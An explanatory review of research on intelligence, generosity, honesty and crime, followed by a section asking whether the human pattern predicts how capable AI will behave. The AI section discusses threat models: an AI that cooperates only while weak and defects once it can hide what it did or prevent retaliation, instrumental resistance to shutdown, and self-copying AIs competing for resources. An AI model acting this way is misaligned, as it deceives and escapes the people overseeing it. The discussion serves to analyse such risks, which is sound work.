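Even if the result is right, it is poor evidence that intelligent people are callous. In this game, a player who defected on a cooperative partner gained 2 and cost the partner 3. Someone who cared half as much about a stranger's earnings as about her own would still defect if she expected the stranger to cooperate. In the Warwick game, defecting would gain her 2 and cost her partner 36, so she would cooperate even if she cared only a tenth as much about the stranger's earnings as about her own. How kind someone must be to cooperate in a single-round experiment therefore depends heavily on the payoffs.

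A larger body of evidence comes from games in which one player moves first. In a study of trainee truck drivers that Burks, Carpenter, Goette and Rustichini published in 2009, the first player could send money to an anonymous classmate, who then decided how much to send back. Trainees with higher intelligence scores sent more, though Jones points out that one might expect only the less intelligent to take this chance, since the classmate had no financial reason to return anything. Kanazawa and Fontaine note that the link was no longer significant after allowing for people's willingness to take risks, so the higher scorers may have just been readier to gamble. A clever egoist might also send money if he believed that other people were fair enough to repay him.

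A selfish player would not repay anyone, so the second player's choice is more informative than the first's. Higher scorers sent back more than lower scorers when the first player had been generous, and less when the first player had been mean. This is some of the best evidence that intelligent people do more for others than self-interest requires. It is evidence of fairness more than of compassion, because a compassionate person would have less reason to cut his gift when the other player had sent little.

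Experiments on whether more intelligent people are more generous have produced conflicting results. In 2007 Millet and Dewitte studied a game in which four people could contribute to a common fund. Those who gave more than their share were more intelligent than those who gave their exact share or less. But intelligence did not rise steadily with generosity, because those who gave their exact share were, if anything, slightly less intelligent than those who gave too little. Millet and Dewitte think that generous people may give to show that they can afford to.

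In 2012 Han, Shi and colleagues found that highly intelligent Chinese children were no more generous than their classmates in several games, including the dictator game, in which a child divides something with another child who has no say. The intelligent children did behave better in a game where one player proposed a division, the other could reject it, and they then swapped roles. A child whose partner will propose the next division has a selfish reason to be fair, and the more intelligent children may have been quicker to see this.

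### Donations and everyday help

Gifts to charity may be a better measure than laboratory games, which involve small sums and odd rules, but they partly reflect income. Intelligent people tend to earn more, and people with more money can give more without being any kinder. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which verbal ability predicted both whether people gave to charity and how much, even after the researchers allowed for income, wealth, education, health and personality.

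This is better evidence than a simple comparison of gifts, but it does not show why people gave. Charities thank their donors and sometimes publish their names, so a donor may be giving to gain a good reputation. People who read easily may also come across more appeals and understand them better, so they could give more than equally kind people who never heard about the famine.

In a study of their own, Guo and colleagues gave 759 Chinese students a reasoning test and asked them how much they helped relatives, friends and strangers. Intelligence correlated at .29 with the help they reported and at .30 with their ratings of their own empathy. If intelligence and reported help both follow bell curves, a correlation of .29 means that about 27% of people with an IQ of 130 would report helping less than average.

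Carelessness could explain some of this, as it could in Project Talent. The students took part for course credit, and someone who ticked answers at random would score about 63 on the helping questionnaire, well below the average of 83. The link also reversed among students who described themselves as very mindful. The researchers had not predicted this reversal, which would be hard to explain if intelligence simply made people helpful.

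Even if the students reported their conduct accurately, much of it could be self-interested. Guo and colleagues suggest that intelligent people are more aware of the long-term benefits of a good reputation, can more easily replace what they give away, and are better at seeing what someone needs. That last ability would make their help more useful without making them care more about others.

### Lying for gain

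Honesty raises the same difficulty, because lying is often a bad plan. A shopkeeper who cheats his regular customers will lose them, and the cleverer he is, the sooner he should realise it. Hartshorne and May found that more intelligent schoolchildren cheated less. These children may have cared more about honesty, or they may have been more afraid of getting caught. They also had less to gain by cheating on schoolwork, since they already knew more of the answers.

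Economists test honesty by making individual lies impossible to detect. A person rolls a die in private and receives more money for reporting a higher number. Nobody can tell whether any one person lied, but researchers can estimate how many people did. If 600 people roll and 200 report a six, when about 100 should have rolled one, then roughly 100 of them lied. Researchers can then compare the share of sixes reported by people with higher and lower intelligence test scores. A clever egoist would report a six whatever he rolled, or a five if he thought a six would look suspicious. If higher scorers reported no more sixes than expected by chance, they would be giving up money to be honest.

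Questionnaires offer weaker evidence, because people who lie for money may also lie about whether they do. The research on honesty-humility that Michels mentions found no relation with cognitive ability, which suggests that intelligent people are not much more honest for honesty's sake.

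## Intelligence, crime and other serious harm

A player who lies about a die roll costs the experimenter only a few pounds, so to study serious harm, researchers mostly rely on court records. The Nordic countries have some of the best records, because researchers there can link a man's convictions to the intelligence test he took for military service.

### Swedish conscripts and their brothers

Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by...*, followed 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. The army had tested their verbal, spatial, inductive and technical ability at about 18 and scored each man from 1 to 9. The study checked whether each man was convicted of a violent crime between 1973 and 2009. Violent crimes included homicide, assault, robbery, arson and threats, but not sexual offences.

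Men with higher scores had fewer convictions across the whole range of ability. The researchers assume that each man has an underlying tendency towards violent crime, that this tendency follows a bell curve, and that courts convict men beyond a certain point on it. They estimate a coefficient of −0.19, which means that each step up the nine-point scale, worth about 7.5 IQ points, lowers the average tendency by 0.19 standard deviations. Among the full brothers in the study, 6.6% had a violent conviction. At that overall rate, the coefficient implies that about 11% of men with an IQ of 85 had one, compared with 6% at an IQ of 100 and 2.5% at 115.

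The coefficient barely changed, to −0.18, when the researchers adjusted for family income, having a single mother and the size of the home town. But these are crude measures of a childhood, since two families with the same income may treat their sons very differently. The researchers therefore also compared brothers.

| Pairs compared | Coefficient for men in general | Coefficient within pairs | Expected within pairs if family background played no part |
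|---|---|---|---|
| Full brothers | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.14 to −0.17 |
| Half-brothers raised together | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.16 to −0.17 |
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.16 to −0.17 |

The last column allows for measurement error. If the army's test had a reliability of .9, error made up 10% of the variation in scores. Full brothers' scores correlated at .49, so about half of the variation lay within pairs, including all of the error. Error would then make up about 20% of the variation within pairs, and the coefficient should shrink to −0.17 even if family background had no effect. With a reliability of .8, it should shrink to −0.14. For error alone to explain the observed −0.10, the reliability would have to be below .7. The army's previous test, which was probably no better, had a reliability between .80 and .89.

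Something that brothers share therefore accounts for part of the link. On these figures, roughly 60 to 70% of it remains when full brothers are compared. If a man had a 6% chance of a violent conviction, a brother who scored 15 IQ points higher would have a chance of about 4%, and an unrelated man with the same higher score would have a chance of under 3%.

The coefficient in the table shrank least for half-brothers raised apart, which suggests that the shared cause has to do with growing up together. Frisell and colleagues suggest parenting, including neglect or abuse, but had no data on it. Their comparison also cannot remove the influence of traits that brothers share only about as closely as they share ability. These probably include impulsiveness and many genetic influences. The −0.10 therefore does not measure the effect of intelligence itself.

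### Impulsive and planned violence

Ángel Romero-Martínez and two colleagues at the University of Valencia reviewed 131 studies of intelligence and violence against other people. *People who engage in impulsive violence tend to have lower IQ scores* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they found correlations of −.09 to −.20 in data from 33,118 participants. Differences in IQ therefore accounted for 1 to 4% of the variation in aggressive behaviour.

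*Analysis of the intelligence quotient and its contribution to reactive violence* also compared 1,860 violent people with 3,888 non-violent ones, and the violent people scored lower on both verbal and non-verbal tests. An online forum post about the review mentions a correction that cut this difference from 1.86 standard deviations to 0.57. The corrected figure, about 9 IQ points, is much more plausible. It is close to the difference in Sweden, where men with violent convictions scored about 10 points lower than other men.

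The link was mainly with reactive violence, an impulsive response to frustration or threat, such as punching a stranger for spilling a beer. This differs from planned violence, such as a debt collector breaking a shopkeeper's fingers. Romero-Martínez thinks that people who find it harder to put a grievance into words or think of another way out have fewer ways to end a quarrel peacefully. This is plausible, but the pooled studies included measures of hostility and poor anger control, which are much closer to reactive violence than to planned violence. The review is therefore weaker evidence that intelligence makes no difference to planned violence than that intelligent people are less often impulsively violent.

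These averages are no reason to fear a person with a low IQ. *Association between intelligence quotient and violence perpetration in the English general population* (Jacob, Haro and Koyanagi, 2018) used a survey that asked 6,872 people whether they had been in a fight or deliberately hit anyone in the past five years. Of those with IQs of 70 to 79, 16.3% said yes, compared with 2.9% of those with IQs of 120 to 129. Even in the lower group, about five in six people reported no violence, although a single slap would have counted.

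The odds of violence were about 6.5 times higher in the lower-IQ group, but only 2.25 times higher after Jacob and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, habits, childhood adversity and mental illness. People with IQs of 110 to 119 did not differ reliably from those with IQs of 120 to 129.

Latvala, Tideman and colleagues (2023), in *Association of intellectual disability with violent and sexual crime and victimization*, studied 1.2 million people born in Sweden between 1980 and 1991. Men with an intellectual disability who had neither autism nor attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) were no more likely than other men to have a violent conviction. This suggests that low ability does not by itself make men violent; if it did, the risk should be especially high in this group. About 9% of those with a mild disability had a violent conviction by the age of 34, compared with 30% of men who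 had both a mild disability and ADHD, which often makes people impulsive.

Women with a mild disability alone, however, had a higher risk of a violent conviction than other women, though fewer than 3% had one. Men with a mild disability were more likely than other men to be convicted of a sexual offence, whether or not they had ADHD, but only about 3% of men with an intellectual disability had such a conviction. Women with an intellectual disability were far more likely than other women to suffer a sexual assault. Some disabled men may avoid offending because relatives or carers are usually with them, so the earlier result may not apply to men with IQs of 80 or 90 who live alone. Still, it is evidence against the idea that low ability alone makes people dangerous.

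### Whether clever offenders escape conviction

Conviction records leave out offenders who were never caught. Frisell and colleagues think less intelligent offenders are probably easier to identify and do worse under questioning, which would make the link between low intelligence and crime look stronger than it is.

Differences in the chance of being convicted could not easily explain the whole link. If men with IQs of 85 and 115 were equally violent, courts would have to convict the less intelligent offenders more than four times as often to produce the Swedish rates. Asking people what they have done is a better test. Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, compared 13-year-olds in New Zealand who had a police record with others who were delinquent but unknown to the police. The two groups did not differ significantly in IQ, and both scored lower on average than children who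 had not offended. However, few 13-year-olds plan their crimes carefully, so intelligence may do more to help adults avoid being caught.

*Intelligence and Crime*, an encyclopedia article, describes a similar result from Pittsburgh, where Donald Lynam and colleagues asked 430 boys of about 13 which offences they had committed. Those who admitted serious ones, such as stealing cars or selling drugs, had lower IQs than the others. The English survey, which also relied on self-reports, found the same pattern for violence among adults. Self-reports are an imperfect check, though, because clever offenders who have deceived the police may also hide their offences from researchers.

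*The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal* (Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz, 2018) found that among Americans who had broken the law, those with higher verbal intelligence were more likely to avoid arrest. *The relationship between academic achievement and likelihood of police arrest among delinquents* (Yun, Cheong and Walsh, 2013) found the same for young offenders who did well at school. These offenders may have planned better or talked their way out of trouble, but police officers may also be more willing to let good pupils off with a warning. Court records therefore exaggerate how law-abiding intelligent people are, though the self-reports suggest that intelligent people do commit fewer crimes.

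Violence at home seldom reaches a court, so a man may be cruel to his wife for years and have no criminal record. Dolan (2026), in *Study links men’s higher intelligence to fewer abusive relationship behaviors*, describes research in which men with higher general intelligence were less likely to abuse or coerce their partners. If this is right, the link between intelligence and restraint extends to the private cruelty for which some brilliant men are known, though there could still be many exceptions.

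### Self-control, schooling and better prospects

In *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams suggests three reasons why intelligent people offend less. They may have more self-control, foresee the consequences better, and have more to gain from staying within the law. For example, a trainee accountant caught shoplifting could lose a career, and so has more at stake than someone with no job prospects.

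Intelligence seems, if anything, to reduce assault more than theft, which fits self-control better than better prospects as the main explanation. If prospects were the main reason, theft should fall more, because a good salary replaces the proceeds of burglary but does not calm anger. Altikriti (2023), in *Examining the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Arrest Using a Differential Offenses Hypothesis*, analysed two groups of 1,354 and 3,605 young Americans. Those with higher IQs committed fewer aggressive offences, which reduced their arrests, but their property offences increased their arrests. Counting all offences together partly hid both effects.

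But it conflicts with *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, a 2015 study by Joseph Schwartz and colleagues of more than 20,000 Finnish men. Stewart-Williams reports that offending fell as IQ rose in every category of crime in the study. The figures came from official records up to the age of 21, so they may miss more of the thefts that clever offenders got away with, as well as nearly all crimes committed in the course of a career.

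The Swedish results on ADHD also favour self-control as the explanation, since the high rates of violent conviction among men with an intellectual disability were in those who also had ADHD, the group most likely to be impulsive. But self-control could reduce violence even if intelligence does not produce it. The two may have common causes, in which case raising someone's intelligence would not make him less likely to be violent.

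School could also link intelligence with crime. A boy who cannot follow his lessons may play truant, make friends with older truants and start stealing with them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Frisell and colleagues cite research in which children with lower IQs already behaved worse before they started school. The link also does not seem to arise just because delinquent boys try less hard on IQ tests. In *Explaining the relation between IQ and delinquency*, Lynam and colleagues studied 13-year-old boys and found that the link remained after allowing for race, social class and how motivated each boy seemed during the test. They found no support for the idea that delinquency lowers IQ.

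Genes probably contribute to both intelligence and criminal behaviour. *Genetics and Crime* reports on two groups of people born 20 years and 20,000 kilometres apart. Researchers scored their DNA for variants associated with staying longer in education, and people with lower scores were slightly more likely to have a criminal record by midlife. As children, they tended to have lower cognitive ability, less self-control, more trouble with schoolwork and more truancy, and these differences linked their DNA to their later offending. PsyPost's *Sons’ intelligence linked to fathers’ criminal history* (2014) reports a study of more than a million Swedish men. Those whose fathers had criminal convictions scored lower on the army's intelligence tests. The difference shrank when the researchers compared cousins whose fathers were brothers, and shrank further when the fathers were identical twins.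 A father's crimes therefore seem to do little direct harm to his son's intelligence, and inherited influences on both ability and conduct explain much of the connection.

Intelligence may matter most for young people who are already at risk of getting into trouble. Maria Ttofi and colleagues (2016) reviewed 15 studies that measured people's intelligence early and then followed them for years. Among young people at high risk, such as those from harsh or chaotic homes, the odds of staying out of crime were 2.32 times higher for those with above-average intelligence. If half of the less intelligent group offended, about 30% of the more intelligent group would. Among young people at low risk, the odds were only 1.33 times higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

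This is what we would expect if intelligence helped people escape bad circumstances, for example through a scholarship or a trade. A simpler possible explanation is that a child with loving parents and a good school has little risk left to remove. But in a study that followed maltreated American children and a comparison group to an average age of 51, people with higher verbal and reasoning ability had fewer arrests for violence in both groups, and the benefit was smaller for those who had been maltreated. Intelligence may help children cope with poverty more than it helps them recover from abuse.

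None of these explanations requires that intelligent people care more about potential victims. A man may walk away from a fight because he pities his opponent or because he can foresee going to prison.

### Harm that takes ability

Almost anyone can commit assault, but an embezzler has to understand the accounts and usually has to be good enough at a job to be trusted with them. Studies of assault and burglary therefore provide little evidence about the crimes for which intelligence is most useful.

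Adrian Raine and colleagues (2012) compared 21 white-collar criminals with 21 people who had committed other kinds of crime. The white-collar criminals did better on tests of mental control and attention. This suggests how people who commit fraud differ from other offenders, but the study included no law-abiding accountants, so it cannot show whether more intelligent accountants are more likely to steal.

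Research on misconduct at work comes closer to answering this, because everyone studied has a job and therefore some opportunity to abuse it. Erik Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues (2014) pooled 35 samples of employees and found a corrected correlation of −.02 between general mental ability and misconduct such as theft, sabotage and bullying. Ability correlated at .23 with helpful behaviour beyond an employee's duties. Stephan Dilchert and colleagues (2007) found that police applicants who scored higher on mental ability later had fewer recorded incidents of misconduct. But that study counted only detected incidents, and more intelligent officers may know which complaints get recorded. The pooled result is the better guide, and on that evidence intelligence does not make employees noticeably more or less honest.

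The decline in crime may stop at the very top of the intelligence range. In Finland, offending levelled off or rose slightly among the men with the highest scores. In *Criminal Genius*, the criminologist James Oleson (2016) compared questionnaire answers from 465 people with an average IQ of about 149 and 756 people with an average IQ of 115. The higher-IQ group reported more offences, including violent ones. The criminologist David Farrington, in a comment on the book's page at University of California Press, adds that this group was also more likely to avoid detection and punishment.

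The comparison cannot show that geniuses commit more crime than other people. Most of the high-IQ group belonged to an exclusive society for people with very high scores, and Quartz notes that a few were prisoners, who had already offended. People who join such a society and agree to fill in a long questionnaire about their crimes may differ from other clever people, and have perhaps committed more crimes. Oleson also collected the two groups' answers seven years apart. His list of violent crimes included carrying a concealed weapon and attempting suicide, so a high total need not mean many assaults. The book does show that some people with IQs near 150 commit burglary, fraud and more serious crimes, and that some of them describe their crimes without much regret.

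Gustave Gilbert, the American prison psychologist at the Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders, gave 21 defendants a German version of an early Wechsler test before the verdicts. Their IQs averaged 128. Hermann Göring, who had founded the Gestapo and ordered plans for the "final solution", scored 138. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the occupied Netherlands while the Germans deported most of its Jews to their deaths, scored 141. The lowest score was 106, for Julius Streicher, who had published a crude anti-Semitic newspaper.

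Göring and Seyss-Inquart show that highly intelligent people can be extremely cruel, but the defendants' average of 128 does not show that intelligence makes people more likely to be cruel. The Allies had chosen these men because they had run ministries, armies and banks, and senior officials in a decent government would probably score well too. The highest scorer, the banker Hjalmar Schacht with 143, was one of three defendants the court acquitted. To learn whether clever Germans were more or less likely to take part in the killing, researchers would need the scores of Germans who refused, and of the thousands of ordinary policemen, clerks and soldiers who carried out most of it.

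### How often and how much

Most of the studies above count offenders or the offences each one committed. Few measure how much harm an offence did. Frisell and colleagues counted a man once whether he had punched one person or killed several.

The total harm a group does is the number of people who do harm multiplied by the average amount each does. If intelligence cuts the number of offenders to a third but the average offender does more than three times as much harm, the total still rises. The figures below are invented.

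| | 1,000 people of average ability | 1,000 people of high ability |
|---|---|---|
| People who do serious harm | 60 | 20 |
| Of these, people who each harm 2 victims | 60 | 19 |
| Of these, people who each harm 500 victims | 0 | 1 |
| Total victims | 120 | 538 |

A stranger would be safer meeting someone from the high-ability group, since only 2% of its members do any serious harm, compared with 6% of the others. But the high-ability group's members harm more than four times as many people in total, because one of them is responsible for nearly all the group's victims.

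Some real crimes are as lopsided as this. Bernard Madoff, an American financier whose fraud collapsed in December 2008, lost about $17 billion that clients had given him. The FBI put the losses from all reported robberies in the United States in 2009 at about $500 million. A public inquiry found that Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients over 23 years, mostly by injecting them with an opioid. Nobody has published an IQ for either man. But Shipman needed a medical degree to get the drug and his patients' trust, and a medical degree is very hard for a person of low ability to earn.

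Ordinary studies will usually miss such people. If one person in 100,000 does harm on this scale, a survey the size of the English one has about a 7% chance of including at least one such person. Researchers can therefore be fairly confident that intelligent people are violent less often and still have almost no idea whether they do less harm in total.

The total may not rise with intelligence. Able people also prevent a great deal of harm, as doctors, engineers and auditors, and the table leaves this out. The scale of harm depends on more than ability. A dull man who inherits an army can kill more people than a brilliant man with a knife. Göring was clever, but he needed control of a state and huge numbers of people, most of them presumably of average intelligence, to carry out its orders.

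## Whether the human pattern tells us anything about machines

Intelligent people commit fewer violent crimes than others, and some people take this as a reason to hope that very intelligent machines will be safe. They reason that more intelligent people do less harm, that their intelligence is the cause, that intelligence would have the same effect in a machine, and that the effect would continue far beyond the range of human ability.

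In an online debate about the orthogonality thesis, one participant complained that AI theorists had paid too little attention to research on IQ and crime. Another replied that anyone who wanted to extend the correlation found in humans to superintelligent machines should write out the argument, and would notice its flaws while doing so.

Some of the gaps in the argument from humans to machines are in the human evidence itself. Intelligent people are convicted of violence less often, but hardly anyone has measured how much harm they do in total, and compassion seems almost unrelated to intelligence. When researchers compare brothers, perhaps two-thirds of the link between intelligence and violent crime remains, but brothers also differ in impulsiveness and much else that could explain it. At most, we can conclude that intelligence probably makes people somewhat less likely to be violent.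 Whether it would do the same for a machine depends on how it does so in people.

### What restrains people, and whether it would restrain an AI

Foresight carries over to machines most easily, since any AI that plans well must foresee consequences. But foresight restrains an agent only from harm that would leave the agent worse off. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma that the Warwick students played, a selfish Anna expects to earn 192 units over four rounds by cooperating and only 125 by defecting, because Ben retaliates. Suppose she might be able to prevent him from retaliating, perhaps by hiding what she has done. Success would earn her 50 units in every round, or 200 in all, so defecting is the better choice if her chance of success is above 89%. If success also let her take Ben's 48 units each round, she would earn 384, and a 26% chance would be enough.

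As Anna becomes more capable, foresight may therefore make her more cooperative at first and less so later. People seldom reach the later stage, because even the cleverest person has to sleep and can be outnumbered. If an AI had goals that conflict with ours, foresight would ensure its good behaviour only while the AI was weaker than the people it dealt with or needed something from them. Armstrong notes that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once doing so no longer served its purpose.

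A possible exception is an AI that makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it, as Bostrom suggests one might. Such an AI could continue to restrain itself even after it was no longer weak. But this works only if others can inspect its goals and it makes the change while it still needs their trust.

Fear of punishment deters people partly because each person has only one body, so imprisoning them stops them from offending elsewhere. Bostrom argues that an AI would usually have an instrumental reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not pursue its goal afterwards. The threat of shutdown might therefore deter it. But software can duplicate itself exactly, and an AI that cared only about paperclips would have little reason to avoid losing one copy if another continued the work. The threat would also fail to deter an AI if nobody could detect what it had done,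 and cleverer human offenders seem to be better at avoiding arrest.

Intelligent people also have better alternatives to crime. An accountant who wants a new car can earn the money, while a man who can't find work may steal it. A capable AI would know more ways to get what it wanted, both harmless and harmful, and would choose whichever served its goal best. The accountant stays honest partly because her salary gives her enough. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would never have enough, so an honest income would not remove its reason to steal. This explanation applies best to an AI with modest wants.

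Self-control matters to people because their impulses conflict with their plans. A man who punches a stranger over a spilt beer will often regret it the next morning. An AI without a temper has no such impulse to restrain. If it hurt people deliberately, it would probably do so as part of a plan, and the evidence that intelligence reduces planned violence is weak even among people.

Greater ability might still prevent accidents. The lower-scoring students in Warwick seemed to lose track of a plan they understood, and a more capable AI might be less likely to forget an instruction not to delete a file. That would make an AI with harmless goals safer, but it would also make an AI with harmful goals more likely to achieve them.

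Some of the link between intelligence and good conduct in humans comes from upbringing rather than intelligence itself. Neglectful parents, for example, may both lower a boy's test scores and make him more violent. Something similar could happen with AI if the companies that build the most capable systems also take the most care over how those systems behave. Capability and good conduct would then go together, but only while the companies continued to take that care. Myers and Everett point out that a highly capable language model does not show the same agreement with human morality if it has had no safety training, or if later training has removed the effects.

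The remaining explanation is that most people already care about somebody, and knowledge helps them act on that. Someone replying to Aaronson makes this point in the online discussion *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*. An AI that didn't care about anyone to begin with would use the same knowledge for something else.

### Rockets and the range of possible minds

Bostrom compares an AI with an intelligent alien. The alien would have evolved, so we could guess at some of its motives. It would probably care about food, injury and its young. If its species was social, it might also be loyal to its group, resent freeloaders and worry about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of these things. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build one that wanted only to count the grains of sand on a particular island than one with human-like values.

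In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky pictures all possible minds as a sphere and humanity as a tiny dot inside it. He reasons that people cannot differ much from one another because they belong to a sexually reproducing species. A correlation among humans may not hold among other minds. Among dogs, for example, large breeds die younger than small ones, but across mammals, larger species tend to live longer.

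A participant in the online debate on IQ and crime suggested why clever people might come to share values when clever machines would not. Many human disagreements come from blind faith or loyalty to a group. People who think harder may give these up and be guided instead by desires that evolution gave to nearly everyone. Two AIs that thought just as hard would have no desires in common unless their builders had supplied some.

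Another participant compared the argument from people to machines with an argument about rockets. Large rockets such as the Saturn V have tended to blow up less often than the small rockets of new companies, but this does not mean that a rocket a hundred times larger would be safe if engineers built it carelessly. An opponent replied that large rockets are safer because their explosions cost more, so their builders test them more. Nobody tests clever brains more than other brains, so the comparison does not explain why clever people are less violent. The opponent thought that anyone who believes intelligence has no such effect in machines should explain why it appears to have one in people.

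It is fair to ask why clever people are less violent if intelligence doesn't improve their goals, but foresight, self-control and better prospects largely explain it. These can make people less violent without making their goals any better, and they work because people have tempers, can live well on a salary and are roughly equal in power. The pattern doesn't test the orthogonality thesis itself, which concerns only which minds are possible.

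The rocket comparison still illustrates the danger of extending a trend far beyond the cases that produced it. An IQ score compares someone with other people, so the scale has little meaning for a machine that outperforms everybody. On a bell curve, only about one person in 75 billion, roughly nine times the world's population, would reach even 200. Within the human range, too, the fall in offending may level off among the highest scorers.

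Aaronson is sympathetic to the argument from people to machines, but he expects that Yudkowsky could list at least thirty differences between the two cases. One would be that the gap in intelligence between the mathematician Évariste Galois and an ordinary school bully is tiny compared with the gap between a superintelligence and Galois.

Aaronson doubts that powerful AIs will pursue a single goal obsessively, since neither most people nor today's chatbots do. An AI with several goals could use one to judge another, as people do, but this would help others only if at least one of its goals depended on treating them well. Aaronson thinks a desire for wisdom might be enough, but that relies on moral realism, which some philosophers dispute.

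### Values in evolved minds

If intelligence and values could not exist apart, it would matter less how small a part of the space of possible minds humans occupy. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the two evolved together. Even a bacterium changes direction when food becomes scarcer or poison more concentrated. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, taste substitutes for natural selection, because the poison might otherwise have killed the animal. A cleverer animal can avoid a thorn bush before it feels any pain. On this view, perception and reasoning evolved to pick out what matters for survival and reproduction, so evolved intelligence always has values built into it.

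Heylighen also thinks no mind could cope with the world without many values. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so a game of 60 turns could go in 30⁶⁰ ways, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than there are particles in the universe. No computer could examine them all, and ordinary life offers far more possibilities than chess. The frame problem is the difficulty of ignoring what is irrelevant without first examining it. He thinks living things avoid this problem because their many values direct their attention. An AI that judged every step only by how many paperclips it led to would have too much to calculate, and could never list everything that might get in its way.

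Chess is a reason to doubt this. Chess programs aim only at winning, yet they beat the best human players because they can estimate which positions are promising without following every line of play to the end. Heylighen objects that such shortcuts usually work only within one subject. But an AI could learn shortcuts for many subjects and use all of them for one goal. A mind does need some way of telling what is relevant, but relevance depends on what it wants. A swindler quickly notices that a widow is lonely and has no children nearby, and a kind neighbour may notice the same things for a different reason.

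The values built into evolved intelligence need not be kind, either. Heylighen himself traces selfishness, pecking orders and wars to natural selection. If evolution linked people's intelligence to their values, it linked intelligence to rivalry as well as to affection.

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) describe human values as a combination of values shared with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of culture. For the mammalian part, they draw on Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who identified seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief at separation, and play. These systems depend mainly on regions deep in the brain, below the outer layer that is highly developed in humans and does much of our reasoning.

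If this is right, the capacity to care about others is much older than human intelligence and at least partly separate from it. That would fit the warmth of many people with Williams syndrome and the lack of a clear correlation between compassion and IQ. It also suggests that engineers could reproduce human reasoning in a machine without reproducing the capacity to care.

Sarma and Hay accept the orthogonality thesis and warn against "anthropomorphic bias", the assumption that any AI will behave like a person. They contrast this with "anthropomorphic design", deliberately building an AI that resembles the human mind in important ways. Their proposed AI would begin with a rough model of mammalian values and refine it by watching what people do. A poor starting model could be dangerous. For example, a household robot might serve the family's cat for dinner because it knew that the cat was nutritious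 but not that the family loved it.

The proposal may help an AI learn what people value, but its designers would still have to make it want to act on what it learned. They would also have to choose among the mammalian emotions, which include rage.

### Values learned from human writing

Language models have no mammalian brain, but they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. A model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation. After "Killing innocent people is", it is far more likely to write "morally wrong" than "a type of motor sport". Heylighen argues that writers' values influence all such choices, so models absorb values along with facts. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would not suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible continuation. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to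 language models.

Heylighen puts the probability of the suggestion at zero, which is too confident. He thinks the training texts are highly unlikely to include criminal plans, but people have written crime novels, wartime propaganda and murderers' memoirs. A model that predicts text well has to be able to continue a fascist's speech as convincingly as a nurse's diary. It therefore learns to write like many kinds of people, and its output depends partly on which of them the prompt leads it to imitate. Heylighen accepts that a model's answers to different prompts may imply inconsistent values.

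Training on human writing may give a model excellent knowledge of morality without a settled tendency to act on it. A good novelist can write a convincing saint and a convincing torturer, and we cannot tell from either character how the novelist treats his family. Later training, in which people reward some answers and discourage others, can make a model much more consistent, but its conduct then depends on what the trainers reward.

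Heylighen also denies that language models have any drive to survive or dominate. Living things compete for resources because natural selection favoured those that did, whereas users select AI systems for being useful. This removes one reason to fear them, but Bostrom's argument about shutdown does not require a drive to survive. An AI with a long task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then finish the task. Heylighen answers that a language model considers only steps that seem plausible given all the values it has learned. That is reassuring only if those values are good and still influence the model when they conflict with the task.

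He does see a danger in AIs that can copy themselves. If the copies varied, those that spread best would become the most common, and they might compete with people for electricity. Such AIs could be as intelligent as today's but have very different values, because a different process had selected them. This possibility supports the orthogonality thesis in its original form, even if intelligence and human values go together in today's language models.

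### What AI theory borrows from the human debate

AI theorists took the idea that intelligence and goals are separate largely from Hume, and many of their critics rely on Kant, Gewirth or moral realism. Armstrong also uses the variety of human desires as evidence of what kinds of AI people could build. He thinks designers could probably give the first human-level AIs most of the goals people have, because human goals are the easiest for designers to understand.

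Evidence about people is most useful for understanding machines that inherit something from people. Bostrom's clearest case is an AI made by copying a particular person's brain in detail. It might keep that person's motives even after engineers had made it far more intelligent, though the copying or the later changes could corrupt those motives. A language model inherits less directly, because it learns from what people wrote rather than from their brains. An AI that learned only by trial and error in a simulated world might inherit almost nothing.

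Bostrom predicts the behaviour of other machines from their designers' intentions and competence, and from the instrumental goals that would suit almost any agent. Philosophers who ask whether a clever man will be good can usually assume that he had a childhood, needs other people and feels some reluctance to kill, but AI theorists cannot assume any of this about a machine. Armstrong points out that nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block the explosion because people will die, and asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different.

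He advises designers to work at giving an AI good goals, because high intelligence does not guarantee them. He thinks the designers may well succeed.

### What people infer from a machine's intelligence

Many people seem to expect intelligence alone to bring some self-awareness or good conduct. Myers and Everett tested for this expectation in nine studies with about 3,900 people in Britain. They preregistered all nine, recording their plans before they collected the data.

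In some of the studies, different groups read different descriptions. One group might read that experts had found an AI called OmegaAI extremely intelligent, and another that they had found it very unintelligent. In others, the same people rated an AI before and after reading that a breakthrough had made it superintelligent. Several studies also described a man called Tom, who in some versions took a pill that made him superhumanly clever.

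The table gives Myers and Everett's results for five of the studies. Each figure is the effect, in standard deviations, of greater intelligence on ratings of the AI.

| What participants read about | Morality | Trustworthiness | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who thought AI would surpass people, or would never match them | +0.48 | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| An AI that did well or badly at vaccine research | +0.63 | +1.13 | −0.22 |
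| An AI that experts rated extremely high or very low in intelligence | +0.76 | +1.16 | 0.00 |
| A chatbot that became superintelligent | +0.22 | −0.16 | +0.80 |
| A basic autonomous AI that became superintelligent | +0.38 | +0.37 | +0.68 |

(The first three rows compare different people and the last two compare each person's earlier and later answers, so the sizes are not strictly comparable between the two sets.)

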